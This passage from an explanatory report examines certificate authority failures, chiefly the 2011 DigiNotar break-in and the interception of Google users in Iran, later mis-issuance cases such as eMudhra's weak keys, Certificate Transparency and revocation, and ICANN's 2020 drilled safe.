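| Root-CA | DigiNotar's root, a ministry | 6 | 0 | 7 |
| Qualified-CA | Government and legal signatures | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Taxi-CA | Registration of taxi drivers | 0 | 0 | 24 |
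| Nova-CA | Dutch bar association | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| CCV-CA | Shop payments | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Test-CA | Tests | 27 | 0 | 0 |

All 198 missing certificates came from the Public-CA server, so they may account for nearly all of its 203 unexplained serial numbers. They cannot account for the 33 on the Root-CA, Qualified-CA and Taxi-CA servers, where the logs show no false certificates. Some of these numbers may have innocent causes, such as software errors or applications that staff abandoned. DigiNotar told the investigators that it had been testing the Taxi-CA system intensively, which could explain some of the 24 there. But several of the unexplained numbers belonged to false certificates, and the investigators thought it plausible that most or all of them did.

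DigiNotar's status service, which browsers use to check whether a certificate is still valid, had also received requests about four serial numbers that matched no known certificate and were missing even from the restored files. One of them had 231 requests. Someone was either using certificates that had left no trace on the CA servers or testing the service with invented numbers.

The logs were incomplete. On the Qualified-CA server, which signed government certificates, the logging service was off for eight hours on the night of 2 July, presumably because the intruder had stopped it. The Public-CA log has a gap of six and a half hours on 11 July. The software signed each block of entries, and all but two log files passed the signature check. A valid signature suggests that nobody altered the surviving entries, but the investigators could not establish whether the software would detect a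 missing file.

The HSM might have provided an independent account, since it handled every signature. Its manufacturer recommends sending its logs to a separate server, but DigiNotar had not done so. The HSM kept them only briefly and erased them whenever it was switched off, and someone had already switched it off when Fox-IT arrived. Fox-IT could therefore use suspicious log entries as evidence that something had happened, but it could not rule out suspicious activity that left no entries.

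### The Google certificate in Iran

DigiNotar discovered the intrusion through a daily automated check that compared the certificates on the CA servers with the customer files in its office systems. The check had not been working, and when staff restored it on 19 July, it found certificates that had no customer file. It worked because the two sets of records were kept in different places and the intruder had tampered with only one of them. If the check had been running on 10 July, it could have found the first 283 false certificates within a day or so.

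DigiNotar revoked the certificates it had found, then discovered more on 20 and 27 July and revoked those too. It brought in an outside security firm on 25 July. On 28 July it learned that somebody at an Iranian internet address had checked the status of a false certificate for Yahoo's log-in page. Even so, by the end of the month it believed it had contained the incident.

DigiNotar had missed a certificate, issued on 10 July, that was valid for every address ending in google.com. Its record was gone from the CA server's database, so a check that started from that database couldn't find it. The certificate's serial number survived only in a deleted file that Fox-IT later recovered.

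The false certificate could deceive a browser only if the browser reached the wrong server, so someone had to redirect people who were trying to visit Google. Hoogstraaten and colleagues thought the most likely method was planting forged DNS answers in the resolvers that Iranian users relied on. Requests to check the certificate's status rose in peaks and then suddenly fell, as they would if forged answers kept expiring. Users who connected through foreign proxies were also affected, which is hard to explain if equipment inside Iran was intercepting the connections directly. The investigators inferred the method from DigiNotar's logs because they had no access to the Iranian networks.

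Browsers checked the false certificate with DigiNotar's status service, which reported it as good 654,313 times. The requests came from 298,140 internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran. Most of the other addresses that the investigators sampled belonged to proxies and similar services, which people use to hide their location. The number of victims is uncertain because many people can share an address, one person can use several, and some older browsers did not check certificates with the service. The number was still growing when DigiNotar revoked the certificate.

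DigiNotar's status service worked as such services normally did. A request contained only a serial number, and if that number was not among the revoked ones, the service answered that the certificate was good or, in some cases, that its status was unknown. The prescribed standard allowed this. The design was reasonable as long as a CA knew about every certificate it had signed, but it automatically approved certificates missing from the records. From 29 August, DigiNotar's staff revoked unknown serial numbers by hand. On 1 September, on Fox-IT's advice, they changed the service to report every serial number missing from the office records as revoked.

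The interceptor could probably read the victims' e-mail and collect their Google passwords or log-in cookies. With those, an attacker could have returned later to read stored messages and documents, see location data, and reset passwords at other services such as Facebook. Nobody has established how often this happened, and the investigators noted that finding out would require Google's data.

The duration is also uncertain. *Analysis of ‘Operation Black Tulip’*, by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, cites reports that the eavesdropping lasted two months. The status logs show the Google certificate in use for about one month, from 30 July to 29 August, and heavily from 4 August. But requests about other unexplained serial numbers began on 10 July, so smaller interceptions may have started earlier.

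DigiNotar's own logs contained the evidence throughout August. They recorded hundreds of thousands of requests about a certificate that had no customer file, and comparing the serial numbers in the requests with the office records would have revealed it. Instead, Google's browser, Chrome, detected it. Most browsers accepted the false certificate because DigiNotar's root was on their lists. For Google's own sites, Chrome also checked certificates against built-in information about Google's genuine ones, a technique known as pinning. It blocked the connection and displayed a warning, which a customer of an Iranian internet provider posted on a Google support forum on 28 August. Similar reports followed. Pinning protected Google's sites in one browser, so a victim using another browser or visiting another site would probably have seen nothing unusual.

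Several clues point to an intruder in Iran. The intruder usually connected through computers in other countries but once connected directly for five seconds, revealing a home internet address in Iran. A script on one CA server contained a Persian phrase that had also turned up after a break-in at another CA, Comodo, four months earlier.

### Why every certificate had to go

A CA normally revokes a false certificate by its serial number, but DigiNotar's logs recorded names and not serial numbers. DigiNotar could not match the 198 certificates that investigators never recovered to particular serial numbers, so it could not revoke them individually. The reversed status service solved much of this problem for browsers that checked it.

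A more serious problem was that the CA software may have been able to produce a certificate with the same serial number, name and dates as an existing one, differing only in the public key. DigiNotar itself reused a serial number on 29 August, when it wanted to revoke the Google certificate but could not find it in its system. Staff created another certificate with the same number and revoked that. An intruder could likewise have created a certificate with a genuine customer's number. The status service would then have reported the copy as valid, because the number was in the office records.

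Dates could not separate good certificates from bad ones either, since an intruder could have backdated a false certificate to before the break-in. A customer with a genuine certificate from 2010 could not show that there was no false one like it. Hoogstraaten and colleagues concluded that nobody could rely on any certificate from the affected issuers, and that browser makers had to remove those issuers from their lists of trusted issuers. They cited the technical standard for certificates, which calls for revocation even when someone only suspects that a CA's key is compromised.

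The databases of the eight servers held about 124,000 certificates, including expired ones and tests. Because DigiNotar had not kept independent records, a few hundred known false certificates were reason to reject nearly everything it had signed. The Dutch tax administration, however, took extra precautions and continued to use some DigiNotar certificates, accepting what it regarded as a minimal risk.

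### Six weeks of silence and a state takeover

DigiNotar did not tell the Dutch government about the break-in, although its contract to supply government certificates required it to report serious incidents to Logius, the agency responsible for the government's digital services. *De zaak 'DigiNotar'* (Dirkx, 2012), a review for the government's internal audit service, concluded that DigiNotar had concealed the intrusion and that the problem had therefore come to light far too late.

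The Dutch government found out on 29 August, 41 days after DigiNotar did, when the German government's computer emergency team passed on the report from the Google forum. If DigiNotar had gone public on 19 July, browser makers would have had 16 days to act before the mass interception began. They would probably have had to block all of DigiNotar's certificates, because nobody yet knew about the Google certificate.

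According to the Dutch justice inspectorate's review, *Evaluatie van de rijkscrisisorganisatie tijdens de DigiNotar-crisis*, DigiNotar said in a conference call on 30 August that the intruder had affected only certificates under its own brand, not those it issued for the government. On the afternoon of 2 September, Fox-IT reported that it could not rule out false government certificates. DigiNotar had no good basis for its assurance. The outside firm it hired in July had identified one compromised CA server, but Fox-IT found that the intruder had taken over all eight.

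Ministers met that evening. Officials then called the board of Vasco Data Security International, DigiNotar's American owner, which agreed to let the state take over operations. In the middle of the night the interior minister told the press that the government could no longer guarantee the reliability of its websites and no longer trusted DigiNotar's certificates. State officials took charge on the morning of 3 September.

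The Dutch government took over DigiNotar even though it had just declared the CA untrustworthy, because customers needed time to move to other CAs and somebody had to keep the records and revoke certificates in an orderly way until then. The government also feared that browser makers would otherwise reject every certificate under the Dutch state's root, including those from other companies. Dirkx called the takeover a leap in the dark because its legal basis was not fully worked out.

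Ending trust in DigiNotar suddenly could also have caused harm. Many Dutch organisations used its certificates for automatic exchanges between computers, and officials worried that payments might stop when Microsoft blocked the certificates in its next monthly Windows update. The crisis committee feared that if it called the certificates safe and Microsoft then blocked them, the public would lose confidence in the government. But calling them unsafe might itself cause the disruption. Microsoft agreed to delay the update in the Netherlands by a week. *The DigiNotar Case*, from SCL, a British society for technology law, points out that this allowed possibly compromised transactions between citizens and the government to continue.

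The government had made it harder for itself to decide whether to revoke DigiNotar's certificates. According to Dirkx, it did not know how many each public body had or which services relied on them, and it had left the checking of DigiNotar largely to outside auditors. Officials had to work out which services would fail while they were making the decision. They did not finish revoking the government certificates and those for legal signatures until 28 September, and most of the remaining public certificates followed on 1 November.

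The official reviews of the response are mostly favourable. The Inspectie Veiligheid en Justitie judged that the crisis organisation worked effectively, though it deliberately left out the causes of the break-in. Dirkx praised the speed of the response but thought it owed something to luck, because the threat to government certificates became clear on a Friday, which left a weekend for the most urgent work, and officials had recently taken part in an international cyber exercise. Both reviews came from within the government. The Dutch Safety Board's *Investigation Diginotar* examined how public bodies protect their digital communication with citizens, and called for strong improvement.

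### Lessons and open questions

The interior ministry asked Fox-IT what others could learn from the case. Hoogstraaten and colleagues cautioned that DigiNotar had not necessarily neglected every measure they recommended. Their general recommendations included installing updates promptly, removing unnecessary services from critical machines and hiring different teams to test the defences. They also advised CAs to keep vital systems physically separate from untrusted networks as far as possible. That would suit a root key, but an issuing key is needed to process customers' applications, so some route to it always remains.

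Other recommendations concern detection and evidence. Logs should go to a separate machine, possibly through a one-way gateway, so that an intruder on a CA server can't alter them. A CA should check requests to its certificate status service for unknown serial numbers. The person who manages the servers should not also manage the firewall, because running servers rewards convenience, which conflicts with keeping a firewall restrictive. Separate logs would not have stopped the intruder from signing certificates, but they could have shown which ones were false and perhaps spared some of DigiNotar's issuers.

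The investigators left many questions unanswered. They did not thoroughly examine DigiNotar's backup site, which had its own CA servers and HSM and showed some suspicious traffic. They also could not fully explain how the CA software handled its records. RSA, which made the software, gave them no information they could use in a public report, so they had to reverse-engineer the software.

The intruder may also have tried to use the HSM without going through the CA software, which might have left no entries in that software's logs. Several files that the Qualified-CA server used to communicate with the HSM had unusual timestamps from 2 July, during the intrusion. Their contents were identical to the manufacturer's originals, so Fox-IT concluded that nobody had tampered with the files it found. However, the intruder could have installed altered versions and later put the originals back.

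The investigators did not know whether the HSM and the CA servers could restart and reactivate keys without anybody present. If so, even a record of every card insertion would have missed some activations.

They also did not know whether one smart card could activate several keys, which affects the one clear finding in DigiNotar's favour. The CCV keys were safe if only the card in the vault could activate them. If another issuer's card could also have done so, the location of the CCV card would prove much less, and DigiNotar had no record of where the other cards had been.

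## How have other certificate authorities issued certificates they should not have?

Few other CAs have had a breach like DigiNotar's, in which an intruder controlled the servers that send signing requests to the HSM. When other CAs issued certificates they should not have, usually their signing systems worked as designed and the fault was with someone who could send them a request, such as a reseller with a poorly protected account or a programmer who had made a mistake. The table lists the best-known episodes since 2011.

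| Found | CA | What went wrong | Certificates | Who reported it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Comodo | An intruder used a reseller's account | 9 | Comodo | Comodo revoked them and stayed trusted |
| 2012 | TurkTrust | Two customers got issuing certificates by mistake | 2 issuing | Google | Browser makers blocked both |
| 2015 | CNNIC | An outside company misused an issuing certificate | 1 issuing | Google | Chrome and Firefox stopped accepting new certificates |
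| 2015–2017 | Symantec | Staff tests and unsupervised partners | About 2,600 tests, 30,000 more in doubt | Google and an outside researcher | Distrust, complete by 2018 |
| 2016 | WoSign | Backdating and concealment | About 60 backdated | Outsiders and Mozilla | Distrust |
| 2020 | Let's Encrypt | A software bug | 3 million | Let's Encrypt | 1.7 million revoked within days |
| 2024 | Entrust | Late revocation | Over 26,000 | Entrust | Distrust |
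| 2025 | Fina | Tests on the live system | 12 | A member of the public | Revocation |
| 2026 | eMudhra | A faulty script at a key ceremony | 8 issuing | An outside researcher | Distrust, and withdrawal from the business |

### Resellers and partners

Many CAs have let other companies check applicants for them. Comodo, then one of the largest CAs, gave resellers accounts for approving applications, and its systems signed any certificate those accounts ordered. On 15 March 2011 an intruder used an Italian reseller's account to order nine certificates for Gmail, Yahoo's log-in page, Skype and other sites. Comodo noticed within hours, revoked all nine and alerted browser makers, who blocked the certificates in updates over the next week or so.

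The intruder never reached Comodo's own systems, so Comodo, unlike DigiNotar, could rely on its records and list every false certificate. Browsers kept Comodo on their lists of trusted authorities, and Comodo started reviewing its resellers' approvals before signing certificates.

In September 2015 Google searched public certificate logs and found a certificate for google.com that it had never requested. Symantec's staff had issued it as a test. Symantec first counted 23 such test certificates, but a wider search found another 164 for domains that belonged to other people and 2,458 for domains that nobody had registered.

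In January 2017 Andrew Ayer, who runs the certificate monitoring company SSLMate, found more suspicious test certificates from a South Korean partner that could approve certificates on Symantec's behalf. Google concluded that Symantec had failed to supervise four such partners and that at least 30,000 certificates issued through them could not be trusted. Symantec replied that only 127 were wrong and that they had harmed nobody.

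Symantec's figure covers certificates with a known fault, while Google's covers all those whose checks nobody could vouch for. Google's figure determined the outcome, because a browser maker has to decide whether to accept certificates that nobody has examined individually. Chrome stopped accepting Symantec's certificates in stages, finishing in October 2018. By then Symantec had sold its certificate business to DigiCert, another CA.

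### Issuing certificates in the wrong hands

Anyone with an issuing certificate and its key can sign certificates for any website, unless the CA has written a restriction into the issuing certificate. In August 2011 TurkTrust, a Turkish CA, used the wrong template and sent issuing certificates to two customers who had ordered ordinary website certificates. One customer, Ankara's public transport authority, later installed its certificate on a firewall that inspected encrypted traffic. The firewall automatically signed a certificate for Google's sites. Chrome detected that certificate on 24 December 2012 through pinning, as in the DigiNotar case, 16 months after TurkTrust's mistake.

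In March 2015 CNNIC, the Chinese agency that runs the .cn domain, gave an issuing certificate to MCS Holdings, an Egyptian company, on condition that MCS sign certificates only for domains it had registered. MCS put the key in a device that intercepts encrypted traffic, and the device signed certificates for several Google domains. MCS said this was a mistake made during a lab test.

The condition existed only in the contract between the two companies. CNNIC could have written the permitted domains into the issuing certificate, and browsers would then have rejected certificates for any other domain. Google caught the misuse within days, again through pinning. Chrome and Firefox stopped accepting new certificates from CNNIC but allowed existing ones for a time.

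### Faulty checks

Before signing, a CA has to check that the applicant controls the domain, and this check has failed in several ways. SSLMate's *Timeline of Certificate Authority Failures* begins in 2008, when the researcher Mike Zusman obtained a certificate for Microsoft's live.com from the CA Thawte. Thawte confirmed applications by e-mail and accepted an address that Zusman had registered at live.com, as anyone could.

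Software now does most of this checking, so one bug can affect many certificates. On 29 February 2020, Let's Encrypt found a bug in the code that reads the DNS record naming the CAs allowed to issue certificates for a domain. When a certificate request covered several domains whose records needed rechecking, the software checked one domain several times and skipped the others. The bug had been in the code since July 2019 and affected 3,048,289 certificates, about 2.6% of Let's Encrypt's active certificates at the time.

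Let's Encrypt fixed the code within hours and revoked 1.7 million of the certificates in five days. It identified only 445 of these as belonging to domains whose records forbade it to issue them. It left more than a million others in place because revoking them would have broken websites whose owners had not yet replaced their certificates. The remaining certificates all expired within three months.

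A CA can also follow every rule and still issue a certificate to the wrong person. *Google says counterfeit TLS certificates of major services stolen by hackers* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes how attackers hijacked three country-code domains (endings such as .fr or .uk) and obtained certificates for major services. Anyone who controls a country's domain can control the names beneath it, and can therefore pass the CA's test of who controls a name. Checking DNSSEC signatures offers little protection if the attackers have taken over the registry, because the registry publishes the key fingerprints that resolvers compare.

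### Concealment and delay

WoSign, a Chinese CA, lost browser makers' trust largely because it hid what it had done. From 1 January 2016 the rules banned new certificates that used SHA-1, a hash function that had become too weak to resist forgery. WoSign issued about 60 of them after the ban and backdated them to December 2015. It had also bought the Israeli CA StartCom without telling browser makers, and denied it when they asked.

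Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, investigated in public and published its findings. It stopped accepting new certificates from either company in October 2016, and it also stopped accepting audits by the Hong Kong branch of Ernst & Young, WoSign's auditor. WoSign had also made technical errors, such as giving a certificate for GitHub's main domain to a user who controlled only a subdomain. Browser makers have often forgiven such errors when the CA reported them promptly.

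Entrust, an American CA, lost Google's trust even though it had concealed nothing. DigiCert (2024), a competitor, writes that Entrust had admitted mis-issuing more than 26,000 certificates a few months before Google announced the distrust in June 2024. The certificates lacked a required link to Entrust's policies. Nobody could have used this fault to impersonate a website, but the rules gave Entrust five days to revoke the certificates, and it missed the deadline to spare its customers disruption.

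Google had lost patience with a series of such incidents, and in 2025 it applied similar reasoning to Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary. The Stack's *Chrome to warn over certs from Taiwanese, Hungarian CAs* quotes Google's complaint that the companies had broken rules repeatedly, promised improvements and made no measurable progress.

Website owners reasonably object that this strictness burdens them even though no attacker has gained anything. Browser makers can answer that a CA that cannot replace 26,000 certificates within five days after a paperwork error would also struggle to do so after a break-in.

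### Eight weak keys at eMudhra

The most serious case of 2026 began at a key ceremony on 30 April 2025, when eMudhra, an Indian CA, created eight issuing keys, six for website certificates and two for certificates used to sign software. Some customers wanted their certificates issued from data centres in the United States or Europe, so eMudhra planned to encrypt the keys with a wrapping key and send them there.

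Hochstein (2026), in *Quick thoughts about the eMudhra incident*, quotes eMudhra's account from Mozilla's incident tracker. The HSM first generated a sound key for each issuer. To rehearse the transfer, the script then encrypted each key, decrypted it and loaded it back, a step eMudhra had approved as a deviation from its usual procedure. Because of a flaw in the code, the key that came back was a different and much weaker one with the same label. The participants used the weak keys to request the certificates, and eMudhra's root signed them. In May 2025 Sectigo, formerly Comodo, signed certificates for the same eight keys with one of its own roots, so software that trusted either company would accept them.

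The weakness is easy to explain. In the type of cryptography that eMudhra used, the private key is a number d, and the public key is

d × G

where G is a fixed point on a curve and the multiplication follows the curve's own arithmetic. Going from d to the public key is quick. The only way back is to search for d, and d should be a random number of 384 bits, with about 10¹¹⁵ possible values. All eight of eMudhra's keys were numbers below 256. Helme (2026), in *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds*, recovered every one of them from the public certificates in less than a second. One was the number 4.

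The HSM could not prevent this because it protects keys from being copied, and nobody needed to copy a key. The certificates passed all the usual format checks. Comparing the public half of each reloaded key with that of the original would have exposed the fault during the ceremony, since the rehearsal made sense only if the two matched.

A researcher named Wayne reported the keys to the browser makers on 17 October 2026, 535 days after the ceremony. Wayne had signed a short message with each key as proof, according to *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026). Jackson writes in *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates* that Mozilla received the report at 20:06 UTC and had blocked the certificates in Firefox by 22:59. Chrome blocked them the same day, Apple on 19 October and Microsoft on 20 October.

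Two days after that, eMudhra announced that it would leave the global market for website certificates. Google still ended Chrome's trust in new certificates under eMudhra's remaining root from 17 November. Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (2026) says the company had not convincingly shown that its other keys were safe.

Hochstein points out that two precautions contributed to the failure. The customers had asked for regional data centres for security reasons, and the faulty step was a test. Each made the ceremony more complicated than eMudhra's usual one.

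### How often does this happen?

The best count is in *A complete study of P.K.I. (PKI's Known Incidents)*, by Serrano, Hadan and Camp. They read more than 1,300 entries, mostly in Mozilla's tracker, and kept 379 incidents in which a CA or its auditor was clearly at fault. One incident dates from 2001 and the rest from 2008 to early 2019.

Software bugs were the most common cause of mis-issued certificates, followed by failure to comply with the rules, according to Help Net Security's *Analysis reveals the most common causes behind mis-issued SSL/TLS certificates*. Most incidents had little to do with intruders. Sectigo's *New TLS certificate incident research* reports that 12 incidents (3.17%) involved rogue certificates, a term usually applied to certificates for names whose owners never approved them, and another 18 (4.75%) involved suspected ones.

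These numbers give a rough base rate. Mozilla's list had 57 CAs in February 2019. If it had about that many throughout the 11 years, the 12 known cases amount to one per CA every 52 years, or roughly one a year across the whole list. Including the 18 suspected cases raises the rate to one per CA every 21 years. The estimate ignores undiscovered incidents, and some of the CAs at fault were not on Mozilla's list in their own right, so it could be off by a factor of two or three.

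Abbott, Blasio and colleagues, in *PKI incident reporting trends*, gathered 597 reports from Mozilla's tracker up to December 2021. The earlier study had 348 from the same source. If the two teams counted in the same way, the tracker gained about seven incidents a month in the later period, up from fewer than three before. CAs were probably reporting more of their mistakes rather than making more of them, because browser makers had begun to insist on public incident reports.

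None of the episodes in the table involved a stolen root key or a ceremony subverted by an attacker, and investigators at DigiNotar found no sign that anyone had copied a root key. The participants in eMudhra's ceremony made an honest mistake, as did several CAs whose faulty ceremony-signed certificates came to light in 2020. In Serrano and colleagues' sample, 8% of incidents involved known or suspected rogue certificates, so stolen root keys must be rarer than that.

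A careful thief would not announce the theft, and copying a key leaves the original in place. The lack of public reports is therefore weaker evidence against theft than against failures that are easier to notice. It is also hard to say how much the key ceremonies helped prevent theft, because attackers who could get certificates through a reseller's account had no reason to go after a root key in a vault.

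### Certificate Transparency

In six of the nine episodes in the table, someone outside the CA raised the alarm. Certificate Transparency (CT) makes that easier by placing certificates in public, append-only logs that anyone can search. Google's engineers developed it after the DigiNotar break-in. It works as follows:

1. Before issuing a certificate, the CA sends a draft of it to several logs, which different organisations run.
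2. Each log returns a signed timestamp, with which its operator undertakes to publish the entry, typically within 24 hours.
3. The CA adds the timestamps to the final certificate and signs it.
4. The browser checks the timestamps and rejects the certificate if too few logs have signed, usually fewer than two.
5. Domain owners, or companies they hire, watch the logs for certificates they did not order.

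A log would be of little use if its operator could quietly remove entries. Operators therefore arrange the entries in a hash tree. With four certificates, the log computes a hash of each, h₁ to h₄, and then combines them in pairs:

h₁₂ = H(h₁, h₂), h₃₄ = H(h₃, h₄), root = H(h₁₂, h₃₄)

The operator signs and publishes the last value, called the root. To prove that the third certificate is in the log, the operator supplies only h₄ and h₁₂. The checker hashes the certificate to get h₃, combines it with h₄, combines the result with h₁₂ and compares the outcome with the published root. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log of a billion certificates needs a proof of about 30 hashes. Altering or deleting an old entry changes the root, so anyone who saved an earlier root can expose the change. A dishonest operator could still show different trees to different people, which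 is one reason browsers ask for more than one log.

If browsers had required CT timestamps during the DigiNotar attack, the intruder would have had to publish the false Google certificate to fool them, and Google could have seen it weeks before a user in Iran did. In the eMudhra case, the logs contained no certificates signed with the weak keys, so browser makers could conclude that nobody had attacked users of browsers that enforce CT.

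Helme notes that most non-browser software that makes secure connections, including common download tools and programming languages, checks neither CT nor revocation by default. An attacker could have used eMudhra's keys to attack such software without leaving any public trace.

### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

CT also depends on someone reading the logs. Cloudflare runs a public DNS resolver at the address 1.1.1.1, and software that connects to it securely expects a certificate for that address. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian financial agency with its own CA, issued 12 certificates for 1.1.1.1 without Cloudflare's permission. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) lists when Fina issued and revoked each one.

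Fina told Cloudflare that it had been testing its live system and had entered the IP addresses incorrectly. The timeline suggests a repeated practice more than a single mistake. Fina revoked five of the certificates within 33 minutes of issuing them and four others after weeks, all before any public complaint. The remaining three were still valid when the problem became public, one of them more than three months after it was issued. Fina's staff had therefore handled certificates for Cloudflare's address many times, but Cloudflare learned of them from other people.

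All 12 were in the public logs, where Cloudflare could have found the first more than 18 months earlier. The company was unusually well placed to do so because it operates CT logs and sells alerts about certificates issued for customers' domains. It gives three reasons for missing them. Its alert system did not cover certificates for IP addresses. It had so many names and certificates that staff could not have kept up with unfiltered alerts. Because of that noise, it had not turned on alerts for all its domains.

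Someone posted about the certificates on the forum Hacker News on 1 September 2025. Over the next two days Cloudflare received two reports through its own security reporting channel and misjudged both. On 3 September its team noticed a message on a public mailing list and began to investigate within 34 minutes. Fina revoked the remaining certificates the next morning.

Cloudflare found no evidence of misuse. Only Microsoft's software and a European trust list accepted Fina's certificates by default, and an attacker would also have had to redirect users' traffic. Fina said it had kept the private keys under its control and destroyed them, but Cloudflare could not verify this. Cloudflare also called the discovery lucky, because most DNS software does not require Certificate Transparency (CT) timestamps and would have accepted the certificates even if Fina had left them out of the CT logs.

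eMudhra's weak keys went unnoticed in much the same way. Anyone could have tested the public certificates in milliseconds, and apparently nobody who meant to report the result did so for 17 months. Domain owners have a reason to look for their own names in the logs, but it was nobody's particular job to test whether a CA's keys were strong.

### Revocation

Once someone has found a bad certificate, the CA can revoke it, within 24 hours in serious cases and five days in most others, but this only protects users if their browser receives the revocation. Most browsers that check each certificate with the CA load the site anyway when no answer arrives, since otherwise a failure at the CA would make its customers' sites unreachable. An attacker who can redirect traffic can also block the answer, so the browser may still accept the revoked certificate.

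Browser makers therefore increasingly collect revocations themselves and send them to users. Chrome and Firefox blocked eMudhra's keys this way, without requiring users to install an update or restart. Other programs mostly use a list of trusted roots stored on the computer, and they keep trusting a bad certificate until somebody changes that list. To protect them, Mozilla removed the affected eMudhra root from the list it maintains for Firefox and many other programs. Jackson warned that users outside Firefox would be unable to reach some servers until the servers' owners changed certificates.

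Mass revocation also hurts people whose certificates are harmless. Antipov (2026), in *403 643 сертификата — в мусор*, reports that 403,643 certificates were revoked because of an error in the documentation of the CA GoDaddy, and that browsers then showed warnings on government websites although no attacker was involved. Mozilla Bugzilla's *Microsoft PKI Services* records that Microsoft's CA missed the five-day deadline for revoking certificates. The team that manages Chrome's list of trusted CAs asked why, because it had understood that only about 10% of the domains involved replaced certificates by hand.

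### Distrust

Browser makers can threaten a CA with distrust, which normally ends its website certificate business, but distrust is harder to carry out against a larger CA. Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock had about two months between the announcement and the cut-off. Symantec's certificates were on so many websites that Google took about 19 months from its first proposal to the last step. Meanwhile, Chrome kept accepting many certificates that Google doubted had been properly checked.

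Chrome now uses CT logs to reduce the disruption of distrusting a CA. Under its November 2026 decision on eMudhra, a certificate under the remaining root stays valid until it expires if a log received it by 16 November, and Chrome rejects certificates logged later. Because the date comes from the logs, a CA cannot avoid the cut-off by backdating certificates, as WoSign did to avoid the SHA-1 deadline.

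A few companies decide which CAs to trust, and some of them run CAs themselves. Google makes the most popular browser and runs a CA. Serrano and colleagues identified incidents in which they thought this concentration of power had arguably played a part. Microsoft maintains a list of trusted roots and runs a CA that has broken the rules. Mozilla discusses cases in a public tracker, which provides some check because competitors and outsiders can compare how it treats different CAs.

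### Shorter lifetimes

If revocation is unreliable, the remaining safeguard is the certificate's expiry. The maximum lifetime was five years in 2012 and 398 days from September 2020. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum adopted Apple's proposal to reduce it in stages to 47 days, with no votes against. The 47 days are made up of a 31-day month, half of another month and one spare day, so that owners can replace certificates monthly and still have time to fix a failure.

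If someone misuses a certificate at a random point in its life, it has on average half its term left to run. That was 199 days under the old limit and will be about 24 under the new one. The Forum is also cutting how long a CA may rely on an earlier check that the applicant controls the domain, from 200 days now to 10 in 2029. After that change, someone who sells a domain will soon be unable to get certificates for it.

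The change is also meant to make website owners automate certificate replacement, since nobody can comfortably do it by hand every month. Owners who have automated can also replace a revoked certificate quickly. Entrust's customers would have had less to fear from a five-day deadline if they had automated. But automation adds more software that can fail as Let's Encrypt's did, affecting millions of certificates before anyone notices.

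The 47-day limit on website certificates would not have stopped the attack on Google's users in Iran, which lasted about a month. The limit helps even less when an attacker controls an issuing key, because issuing certificates last for years. Anyone who had worked out eMudhra's keys could have signed a new website certificate each time the last one expired.

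## What happened when a safe would not open in 2020?

Most of the trouble at certificate authorities came from signatures that nobody should have made, but in February 2020 the people entitled to use the root KSK gathered in El Segundo for an ICANN ceremony and could not get it out of a safe. A locksmith drilled for about 20 hours over two days, and the ceremony took place three days late. Kim Davies (2020), the head of IANA, wrote in *Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40* that ICANN had not had to move a ceremony in the previous ten years. Internet users did not notice the delay because the new signatures were not needed until April.

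### A planned lock replacement

The 40th ceremony was due to start at 1 p.m. on 12 February. Its main purpose was to sign Verisign's keys for April to June. Staff also planned to retire an old HSM, according to the slides *Root KSK Management in 2020* (Davies, 2020).

The manufacturer had discontinued the locks on the safes, so IANA first wanted to fit a newer model. Staff do this kind of work in administrative ceremonies, which follow a script and meet the same audit standard as signing ceremonies, but nobody activates an HSM. IANA invites any available crypto officers to watch.

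João Damas, one of the officers in El Segundo that week, describes what happened in *Drilling for the KSK* (2020), on the blog of APNIC, the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region. To replace a lock, staff had to open it one last time. The lock on one safe opened. On 11 February, the lock on the other indicated that the combination was correct, but the bolt did not retract.

The team had to consider whether the safe controller had made a mistake. These locks are awkward to operate, often need several attempts, and impose longer waits after each wrong one. But the combination was correct and the bolt was stuck, which pointed to a fault in the lock. Davies describes the fault as either electrical or mechanical.

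IANA did not identify the safe in its notices, but it was almost certainly the equipment safe, which holds the HSMs. The caption to a photograph of the drilling, published with Damas's account, describes the safe as the one containing a KSK device. The Register's *Internet root keymasters must think they're cursed* (2020) also places key-signing equipment inside it. So staff could not reach the HSMs, although they could still reach the activation cards in the other safe.

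### Four days in El Segundo

The table gives the sequence of events in California time. The times come from Davies's messages to a public mailing list and from the file names and schedule in IANA's published record, *Root KSK Ceremony 40* (2020).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 February | The lock fails during maintenance |
| 11 February, 8:21 p.m. | Davies announces the postponement |
| 12 February | ICANN briefs the crypto officers and agrees a repair plan |
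| 14 February, morning | The repair begins |
| 15 February, 8:54 a.m. | Davies reports that the ceremony cannot start at 10 a.m. as hoped |
| 15 February, 2:10 p.m. | The safe is open, and staff are fitting a new lock |
| 15 February, 5 p.m. | Scheduled start of the ceremony |
| 15 February, 6:21 p.m. | The signing software begins its log |

Davies told the people affected before working out a solution, which was the right order because some of them had flights to change. The repair could not start in time to use the reserve day, 13 February.

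One of several options, mentioned in IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020), was to move the ceremony to Culpeper, Virginia, which has a complete duplicate of the facility. This would have solved the equipment problem, but the officers in El Segundo held keys only to boxes at that site. ICANN would have had to bring in at least three of the seven Culpeper officers at short notice.

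ICANN could also have sent everyone home and called them back later, or changed the plans for the next Culpeper ceremony. Either option would have taken weeks. Drilling was expected to be quicker, provided that enough officers could wait. According to *Update on Root KSK Ceremony 40* (Davies, 2020), the officers helped develop the plan at the briefing on 12 February.

The quorum required three officers to stay, and Damas was one of the three ICANN found. Officers normally travel only for the ceremony day and the reserve day. If one of the three had fallen ill or had to leave, the ceremony could not have gone ahead until a replacement arrived, even with the safe repaired. ICANN's own staff also had to be there, but ICANN could ask them to work through a weekend.

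### Twenty hours of drilling

The locksmith had to drill into the lock assembly, as the manufacturer prescribes for a lock that fails this way, and remove the bolt. The team expected the drilling to take a few hours, but the work set off mechanisms designed to defeat burglars, which Davies attributes to unusual materials in the safe's construction. Nobody could see inside, so the team was guessing at what had broken and worried about making it worse.

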